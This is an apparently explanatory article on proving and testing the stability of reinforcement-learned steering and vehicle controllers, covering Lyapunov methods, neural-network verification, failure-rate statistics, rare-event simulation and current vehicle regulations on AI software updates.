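Nobody can simulate every possible drive, but Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 that this isn't necessary. It is enough to find an energy-like function $V$ with

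$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t) \;\text{ for every other state.}$$

For example, take the earlier steering model, in which a car's distance from its path grows by 20% a step without steering, and limit the command to between −1 and 1:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + 0.5\,u_t, \qquad u_t = -2x_t \;\text{ within the limit}$$

Up to 0.5 m from the path, each step removes 80% of the error. Further out, the command stays at its limit and the next distance is $1.2x - 0.5$, which is smaller than $x$ when $x$ is below 2.5 m. The function $V = x^2$ therefore falls at every step within 2.5 m of the path, so the car returns to the path from anywhere in that range. From 2 m it moves to 1.9 m, then 1.78 m. From 3 m it moves to 3.1 m and keeps moving away.

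This algebra is impractical to do by hand for a neural network, so researchers usually train a second network to serve as $V$. Some only add Lyapunov's conditions to the training loss, some check them at sampled states, and some give the strongest result by proving them for every state in a region.

### A Lyapunov condition in the training loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, extended SAC with a network $V$ that should satisfy

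$$\alpha_1\|x\|^2 \le V(x) \le \alpha_2\|x\|^2, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\alpha_3)\,V(x_t).$$

If both conditions hold everywhere, the system is exponentially stable with $C = \sqrt{\alpha_2/\alpha_1}$ and $\eta = \sqrt{1-\alpha_3}$. With the settings used ($\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = 2$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.15$), the error could grow by up to about 30% in the first step but would have to fall to half its initial value within 13 steps.

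The training program draws recorded stretches of driving, typically 20 steps long, and penalises $V$ wherever it breaks the conditions. If the error in a stretch did not shrink fast enough, the loss instead discourages $V$ from falling there, so that $V$ marks the failure. The policy's objective then gets an extra term,

$$A_{t,k} = (1-\alpha_3)^k\,V(x_t) - V(x_{t+k}),$$

which is positive when $V$ has fallen faster than required over $k$ steps.

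Enough reward can outweigh this term, as with a fixed penalty, and the loss covers only the recorded states. Zhang and colleagues tested the best of five trained policies from 100 random starts in each of six simulated tasks. In the car-tracking task, 99% of the runs came within 0.01 of the target, compared with 85% for ordinary SAC. In the pendulum task, the figures were 98% and 74%, and every run succeeded in the other four tasks.

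These are good results for a training method. But the paper claims the method guarantees stability by design, and the few failures contradict this. If $V$ had met the conditions at every state the runs could reach, none could have failed. The method also treats the system's dynamics as unknown, so a solver would have no equations to check $V$ against.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles* (Cornet, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied a similar combination of SAC and Lyapunov analysis to steering at the friction limit. The tests, all in a vehicle simulator, included lane changes at 50, 75 and 100 km/h and collisions at impact speeds of 12.6 to 18 km/h that destabilised the car. The car also followed a race track using 80 to 90% of the available friction. Using 90% of the friction means cornering at about 95% of the highest possible speed.

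Cornet reports that the method was safer and more stable than SAC and MPC, and recovered from larger disturbances. One control strategy kept the car stable at the friction limit but allowed unstable motion when the car needed it to avoid danger. The tests suggest that the Lyapunov term improved training, but they don't establish a region from which the car always recovers.

A supervisor can also enforce a Lyapunov-like condition while the vehicle drives. In *Reinforcement Learning Goal-Reaching Control with Guaranteed Lyapunov-Like Stabilizer for Mobile Robots*, Heydari Shahna, Alizadeh Kolagar and Mattila (2026) added such a supervisor to a learned policy and validated the system on a 6,000 kg wheeled robot on slippery ground. They report that the share of test runs reaching the goal rose from 84.6% to 99.0%. Their formal guarantee does not cover this improvement. It assumes that the original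 policy reaches the goal with probability at least $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is here an allowed failure rate, and ensures only that the supervisor preserves this minimum. If the original policy fails in 15% of runs, the guaranteed success rate is 85%.

### Checking the condition at samples

Researchers can test a finished controller by simulating many drives or by searching for states at which $V$ rises. A common search method starts from random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse.

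Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers for a cart balancing a pole and for a drone flying in a vertical plane. After the first training stage, all the controllers passed the test with simulated trajectories, but none passed the search for violations. They passed the search after a second stage, which trained them on the violations it had found.

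This $V$ can't be used to prove stability for states whose trajectories pass through a violation. Those trajectories may still reach the target, since $V$ can rise briefly on the way.

More than a million sampled trajectories of a drone with 12 state variables reached the target, but a longer search still found violations. A million successes suggest a failure rate below about three in a million, if future starts come from the same distribution as the samples. But sampling can easily miss failures concentrated in an unusual combination of states. A box that spans a quarter of the range in each of 12 dimensions takes up one part in 17 million of the space, so a million uniform samples would probably miss it. A car is more likely than usual to be in such a state during an emergency.

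### Proving the condition over a whole region

A verifier divides the region into cells and calculates bounds that hold for every state in a cell. In the one-dimensional example, a car between 1 and 2 m from the path will be between 0.7 and 1.9 m away after the next step. A simple verifier compares the largest next distance, 1.9 m, with the smallest current one, 1 m. It can't rule out an increase, because it doesn't keep track of the fact that the largest next distance comes from the largest current one.

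Smaller cells solve this. If a cell spans 1 to 1.1 m, the car moves from anywhere in it to at most 0.82 m, so the distance always falls. Near the edge of the region of attraction, the distance falls only slightly, so the cells at 2.4 m must be narrower than 17 mm. The number of cells also multiplies with each added dimension.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) applies this idea to neural controllers. The networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. The program introduces a yes-or-no variable for each unit that could switch within a cell, and replaces the curved equations of motion with straight-line upper and lower bounds. A solver then looks for the largest possible increase in $V$. If even the upper bound on this increase is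 negative, $V$ falls throughout the cell. Loose bounds can cause the program to reject a valid $V$, but not to accept an invalid one.

Even if $V$ falls at every step from the checked region, the car might not return, because one step could take it into unchecked states outside. The program therefore finds the lowest value of $V$ in a border around the region, wide enough that the car can't cross it in one step. It certifies only the states in the region with a lower $V$ than this. Since $V$ keeps falling from these states, the car can't reach the border and stays inside the region.

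Close to the target, the fall in $V$ becomes too small to verify numerically, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target. Their proof can therefore show that the car gets close to the path, but not that the error goes to zero. This hardly matters for driving if the neighbourhood is a few centimetres wide.

The computation can also use the structure of $V$. In *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), $V$ is a ReLU network, which divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each one. The lowest value of $V$ on each piece is at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether $V$ is positive. The slope of $V$ is constant within a piece, which makes the decrease condition easier to check.

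In their example, a network with eight units produced 16 pieces, and ten of them contained violations although the system was stable. A check can therefore fail just because $V$ was badly chosen. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking this type of $V$ is co-NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can efficiently rule out violations in every case.

### Which systems have researchers verified?

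Ledesma Martin and Pauli verified a path-tracking controller that steers a car at 2 m/s around a circle of 10 m radius, using only the distance from the path and the heading error. The controller has 177 parameters and updates its command every 0.05 seconds. With their best type of network as $V$, the certified region had an average area of 24 m·rad (distance times angle). A simple quadratic function gave a larger region, 56 m·rad, so a neural $V$ isn't always better.

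Li and colleagues verified a path-tracking controller in about four seconds, compared with roughly two minutes for an older solver. Verification took 21 hours for their four-state cart and pole. For their six-state drone, they proved only that it stays within a set around the target. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports much faster verification for a drone of the same type. One of the largest verified systems is a ten-state drone in Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*.

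| Simulated system | States | What the proof shows | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a circular path at 2 m/s | 2 | Gets close to the path from 24 m·rad (neural $V$) or 56 m·rad (quadratic $V$) | 156 s or 73 s, including training |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Gets close to the target | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Stays within a set around the target | 58 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane, faster method | 6 | $V$ falls outside a small neighbourhood of the target | 5–8 minutes on a graphics processor |
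| Drone in three dimensions | 10 | Trajectories approach one another while they stay inside a box | 11 minutes, including training |

The car's low speed makes the proof easy. On that circle, the car needs a sideways acceleration of only 0.4 m/s², which a friction coefficient of 0.04 would provide. The model leaves out tyre forces and assumes that the car goes where its wheels point.

The ten-state result from Harapanahalli and colleagues is impressive for its size, but it proves a different property, contraction. This means that any two trajectories approach each other at a minimum rate under a suitable measure of distance. The proof applies only while the drone stays in a box that extends 10 m in each direction and allows speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis and up to 22.5° of roll and pitch. Some simulated trajectories left the box, although they later returned. The paper's simplest condition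 for ruling this out covers only starting positions within about 5 cm of a hover at the centre, because a drone starting farther away could exceed the tilt limits on its way back. The true safe range may be much larger.

A model of a car near its handling limit needs about seven states, including the steering angle and wheel speed, or eight with friction, so the number of states is no longer an obvious obstacle. The peak of the tyre curve is harder to deal with. Existing racing policies are also much larger than the verified path-tracking controller. Ilie and colleagues' racing policy has over 16,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone. The controllers in the table were trained to satisfy a stability condition, whereas racing policies are trained for speed and may have no $V$ that a verifier can confirm.

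### Learning the vehicle model during exploration

Safe model-based RL is an attempt to prove stability without knowing the vehicle's equations in advance. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues, whom Zhang and colleagues name among the pioneers, combined Lyapunov functions with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give a range of uncertainty with each prediction.

The condition on $V$ must then hold for the worst outcome in that range. Suppose a car is 1 m from its path and the model predicts 0.9 m after the next step, give or take 0.2 m. The car might end up at 1.1 m, so the program doesn't accept this state as safe. If more driving closer to the path narrows the uncertainty to 0.05 m, the worst outcome is 0.95 m and the program accepts the state. The car explores only where the condition already holds, and the accepted region can grow as data accumulate.

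This is a more careful way to explore than adding random noise to the steering. However, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and it assumes that the car behaves similarly in similar states, which is not true when it hits a patch of ice.

### What every proof assumes

The one-dimensional example shows what happens when an assumption fails. The proof said that the car returns from anywhere within 2.5 m.

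| Assumption | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle model and friction | Steering has a third of its effect, as it might on snow | The region of attraction shrinks to 0.83 m |
| State estimate | The measured distance is wrong by 20 cm | The car settles 25 cm from the path |
| Actuator lag | Each command takes effect one step late | Small errors swing from side to side without shrinking |
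| Sampling rate | The controller updates its command only every third step | Small errors nearly double at each update and change sides |

The published proofs make similar assumptions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli assume known equations, exact measurements and a fixed interval of 0.05 seconds. Harapanahalli and colleagues assume that the controller sets the drone's rates of rotation directly, without a lag or a limit. One stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces a drone's equations with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof for that benchmark applies to the drone's equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the equations.

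Designers can relax some assumptions by requiring $V$ to fall for every friction coefficient in a range and by adding the actuator's position to the state. A policy with memory also needs its stored measurements in the state, which makes verification harder. In the example, $V = x^2$ falls everywhere within 0.83 m of the path for every steering effect from a third of the full value to the full value. A car that starts there therefore returns to the path even if the friction changes at every step within that range, but the certified region is the one for the worst surface.

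### Why separate proofs don't cover a learner

When a car learns on the road, its controller changes as well. Suppose that the learner alternates between two versions of its weights. Near the path, its distance and heading errors (in suitable units) follow one of two matrices:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so either version is stable if it stays in place. But version $A$ first turns a heading error into a distance error twice as large, and version $B$ does the reverse. If the versions alternate, two steps multiply the errors by

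$$AB = \begin{bmatrix} 4.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix},$$

whose larger eigenvalue is about 4.5. A distance error of 1 grows to 4.25 after two steps and 19 after four.

Each version has its own Lyapunov function. With $x_1$ for distance and $x_2$ for heading, $x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$ falls at every step under $A$, and $10x_1^2 + x_2^2$ falls at every step under $B$. But starting from a distance error of 1, one step of $B$ raises the first function from 1 to about 40. Proving that each version is stable on its own therefore doesn't prove that a car switching between them is stable.

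Successive versions of a policy usually differ less than these do, but proving each version stable separately doesn't rule out this behaviour. The versions can also have different regions of attraction, so an update may happen when the car is in a state from which the new version can't recover.

### How to make updates safe

The most direct remedy is a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every version of the controller. If the matrices had 0.5 in place of 2, the sum of squares $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ would fall by at least a third at every step under either version, so their order wouldn't matter. No such function exists for the original pair, because alternating them makes the errors grow.

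A learner produces versions that nobody knows in advance, so it has to accept only updates that an existing Lyapunov function covers. Heydari Shahna and colleagues describe a method by Chow and colleagues that builds such a function from an acceptable starting policy and allows only updates consistent with it. That method limits a cumulative safety cost, such as the number of collisions, but doesn't prove that a car returns to its path. To prove stability, the program would have to verify that $V$ still falls with the new weights before the car uses them.

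Verification is too slow to repeat after every update during a drive. It took four seconds for a two-state car model and 21 hours for a four-state cart, while the scale car of Hildisch and colleagues received new weights every second. Engineers could instead verify each new version while the car is parked, or let only a few parameters change and verify the whole permitted range beforehand. In the one-dimensional example without the steering limit, $x^2$ falls for every gain between 0.4 and 4.4, so a learner could change the gain within this range at every step without making the car unstable.

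A minimum time between updates also preserves stability if each version is stable. When every version satisfies the exponential bound with the same $C$ and $\eta$, the error after $n$ steps is at most $C\eta^n$ times its starting value. Once this factor is below 1, the error is smaller than at the last update and the program can switch versions. The matrices $A$ and $B$ must each be used for at least five steps, because the errors still grow by about 0.8% per cycle if they alternate every four steps.

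With the constants that Zhang and colleagues chose for MSACL, the wait would also be five steps if their conditions held everywhere. The scale car drove ten steps with each version of its weights, so this wait wouldn't have slowed its learning. But the calculation requires a proven bound for every version, and nobody had proved one for any of them.

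## How much testing is enough, and what do the rules require?

The published stability proofs don't cover a car near its handling limit, so anyone putting a learned controller on the road has to rely mostly on tests.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

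$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. The scale car that recovered from its easiest skid in all 30 runs could still have a failure rate of up to 9.5%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 runs without a failure, and a single failure raises the total to about 47,000. If each run on a test track takes five minutes, including resetting the car, 30,000 runs take 104 days of testing around the clock.

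Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. A fleet of a million cars that each skid once a year would have 100 failed recoveries a year.

A controller that replaces ESC also has to outperform it, and showing that takes many runs too. If the new controller halves a failure rate of 2%, engineers would need about 2,300 runs with each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

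### Why the bound covers only what was tested

If only 300 of 30,000 clean runs took place on ice, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100 for ice, although it is 1 in 10,000 for the whole mix of conditions.

Runs that share a condition are not independent tests of it. Suppose engineers drive 1,000 runs on each of 30 randomly chosen types of tyre, all without a failure. Those 30,000 runs count as only 30 tests of whether the controller works on other types, so up to 9.5% of tyre types could still make it fail. In practice, a change of tyres made one of the Lexus drifting policies spin.

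The bound also applies only to the version of the weights that was tested. Even a small update can greatly change some commands, so the old version's test results don't automatically carry over to the new one. The scale car received new weights every second, so no version lasted long enough to complete a lap, let alone 30,000 runs.

Retesting until a version passes creates a similar problem. A controller that fails 9.5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a 30-run test. If engineers test 20 versions that are all this bad, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, so the version they choose needs a fresh test.

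### Rare-event simulation

A simulator makes 30,000 runs cheap, but most of them are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for having done so. Let $f(x)$ be how often conditions $x$ occur on the road and $g(x)$ how often the simulator generates them. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)},$$

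where $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a controller fails only on one kind of icy bend, which comes up in one drive out of 10,000. Ordinary simulation needs about a million runs to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the simulator instead generates the bend in one run out of ten, and each failure counts as a thousandth of a failure to correct for this, 900 runs give the same accuracy.

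Another method, splitting, suits failures that build up in stages. The program runs the simulator until some cars exceed, say, 10° of sideslip. It copies those states, continues from them with new random disturbances until some cars exceed 20°, and repeats the process until some leave the road. If one car in ten passes each of four stages, the failure rate is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the standard error is roughly 20% of that rate.

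Both methods reduce only the error that comes from having too few runs. If icy bends are twice as common on real roads as in $f$, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, the simulator may show no failures, however many runs it does. Importance sampling can also miss faults its designers did not expect. A program that does most of its 900 runs on ice will probably miss a fault that appears in one dry drive out of 10,000.

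Tests on a real car can check the simulator, but they have the same statistical limit. If the simulator correctly predicts the outcomes of all 300 real runs, it could still mispredict 1% of such runs. Those 300 runs are therefore far too few to support a simulated failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Which rules apply?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards, which carmakers use to organise their safety work. UN regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, where an authority examines each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it (type approval). In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles.

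The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | What a neural low-level controller would have to show | Learning after approval |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hardware and software faults don't create an unreasonable risk | No specific procedure, but each change needs an impact analysis |
| ISO 21448 | It performs well enough in foreseeable conditions when nothing is broken | No specific procedure |
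| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in the network's output don't create an unreasonable risk | Not mentioned in the scope clause |
| UN R79 (steering) | The steering is safe with and without faults | Not addressed |
| UN R140 (stability control) | The car passes a series of swerves on a surface with good grip | Not addressed |
| UN R156 (software updates) | The maker can identify and control every software version | Restricted, because a retrained network is a new version |
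| UN R185 (automated driving, not yet in force) | The whole driving system is free of unreasonable risk | Restricted in the same way |

### Faults and poor performance

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. A fault that suddenly turns the steering at speed usually gets the highest rating. For such hazards, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

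Demonstrating this failure rate by driving would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving, so engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of the components. They have no comparable figures for the weights of a neural network.

The standard would still apply to the computer that runs the network. The maker would have to show, for example, that a memory error can't change a weight without being detected and that a late command can't destabilise the car. But a policy that counter-steers too hard on ice because it never trained on ice has no fault in this sense, since the program runs as designed.

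ISO 21448 covers functions that perform badly without a fault, and foreseeable misuse. It requires engineers to look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a low-level controller, these conditions might include a burst tyre or ice on one side of the road. Engineers must also search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet, which is the hard part for a policy whose behaviour outside its training range is unknown.

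ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it applies to safety-related systems in series-production vehicles and covers both inadequate outputs and errors in software or hardware. It describes properties of AI systems that a maker can use to build a safety argument. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't detail specific methods, so a maker would have to work out how to apply the guidance to a policy trained by RL.

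### Steering, brakes and stability control

UN R79 already allows a controller to counter-steer in a skid as "corrective" steering, in which the system changes the steering angle for a limited time to stabilise the vehicle. The maker has to explain the system's functions and safety concept to the authority, which can then test the system with and without simulated faults.

UN R140 requires much the same swerves as the American ESC standard described earlier. The car repeats them in both directions with increasing steering angles, which typically takes a few dozen runs. Even if these runs were a random sample of emergencies, passing all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of around 10%. The test works for conventional ESC partly because engineers can analyse how the controller behaves between the tested angles. A neural network might respond very differently at an untested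 angle, so passing the test is weaker evidence that it will work at other angles.

The rules also give authorities little help in judging a network. The UK's Department for Transport (DfT) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) that R79 and several other UN regulations, including those on brakes, require a functional safety assessment. But the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the talks on vehicle rules, then had no framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system. A UNECE working group is preparing one. Its mandate now runs for another year, and a formal document is due in June 2027, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

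### Can the software change after approval?

UN negotiators have discussed learning in individual cars for years. When they considered Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), the parts makers' association CLEPA named such learning as an open issue. The motoring federation FIA went further in a proposal, presented by Krid (2021), that listed self-learning functions in operation as "not allowed".

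In the discussion of FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA supported R156 approval before deployment for each new version of AI software that affects type approval. The expert from the UN's telecommunications agency said that developers need to freeze and test such software first.

The UN guidance document *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (UNECE, 2024) similarly recommends that updates from AI should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. The word "significantly" is open to interpretation. A 1% change in a steering gain looks minor, but nobody can judge the significance of a change to a neural network by its size alone.

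A more recent UN document is stricter. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, regulated safety systems are not trained incrementally in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the maker must validate and have reassessed before releasing it as a controlled update under R156.

This still lets a fleet learn. Cars can record their skids and send the data to the maker, which retrains the policy, tests it and sends every car the same new weights. A frozen policy with memory also fits these rules, because only its stored measurements change during a drive. It is less clear whether a vehicle model that updates its last layer on the road fits them. It has few parameters, like the estimators in conventional controllers, but it changes weights that came from training.

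Some governments want to make retraining easier. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed certifying how a company develops, tests and monitors its AI, partly so that each model update wouldn't need a new approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under such a scheme, safety would depend heavily on whether the company's tests could detect an update that made the AI worse at handling rare emergencies.

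### Driverless cars

UN R185 covers automated driving systems, which drive without a driver's supervision. The countries at the UN forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, but it is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted six months after that date unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that UN officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027. A parallel regulation with the same requirements includes the United States and China but doesn't oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals.

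Until then, makers in the European Union can use *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) on fully automated vehicles. China has published a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

R185 relies more on audits of the maker's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. R185 sets no separate test for the low-level controller, but its maker would have to show how a wrong command could arise, what would catch it, and how the car would come to a safe stop.

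Simulation can form part of the evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft rules, notes that authorities would judge whether the simulations are suitable and could demand demonstrations or further tests. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from June, would have makers document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools. For a skid-recovery policy, the documentation should give the range of friction and the types of tyre for which the simulator has been compared with a real car.

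Monitoring cars after sale provides more data on emergencies, because a large fleet meets more of them in a month than a test team can stage in years. Crashes are rare even so, and the European Commission is therefore studying warning signs that occur more often, such as near misses. In data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For low-level control, sideslip and the difference between predicted and actual yaw rate might be better warning signs. But monitoring can reveal a weakness only after affected cars are on the road.

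The rules may also change for systems that use one network for everything from perception to decisions. Japan has proposed reviewing how R185 treats these systems, because it is hard to reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. A separate low-level policy is easier to examine, because investigators can feed it the recorded measurements and see what commands it outputs.

### The EU AI Act

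The AI Act classifies AI in a vehicle's safety components as high-risk when the vehicle needs third-party approval, but most of the resulting duties do not apply to cars directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's main requirements into account when it writes future type-approval rules, including those on risk management, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

The AI Act does not ban systems that continue to learn after sale. One requirement the Commission has to consider concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For instance, a car that learns to avoid hard braking would collect little data on it. Whether a car may learn on the road therefore depends on the type-approval rules as well as the AI Act.

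### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes more explicitly between frozen and changing models. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes those that keep learning in service. Freezing ensures that the model in the aircraft is the one the developer tested.

A frozen RL policy would not automatically qualify either, because the paper leaves RL to later guidance. It covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without them. It is also limited to systems that assist or work with a human, whereas a low-level controller in a driverless car has nobody to check its commands.

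### Are such controllers in production?

No carmaker appears to have publicly documented a production car whose steering, throttle or brake commands come from an RL-trained network. The full-size cars in the drifting and emergency-swerve experiments were test vehicles, including the production model that Jiang and colleagues used.

Makers seldom publish how they train their controllers, so a low-level controller trained with RL may exist without outsiders knowing. A maker's claim to use RL would not prove that one exists, because the policy may only plan the path while a conventional controller follows it.
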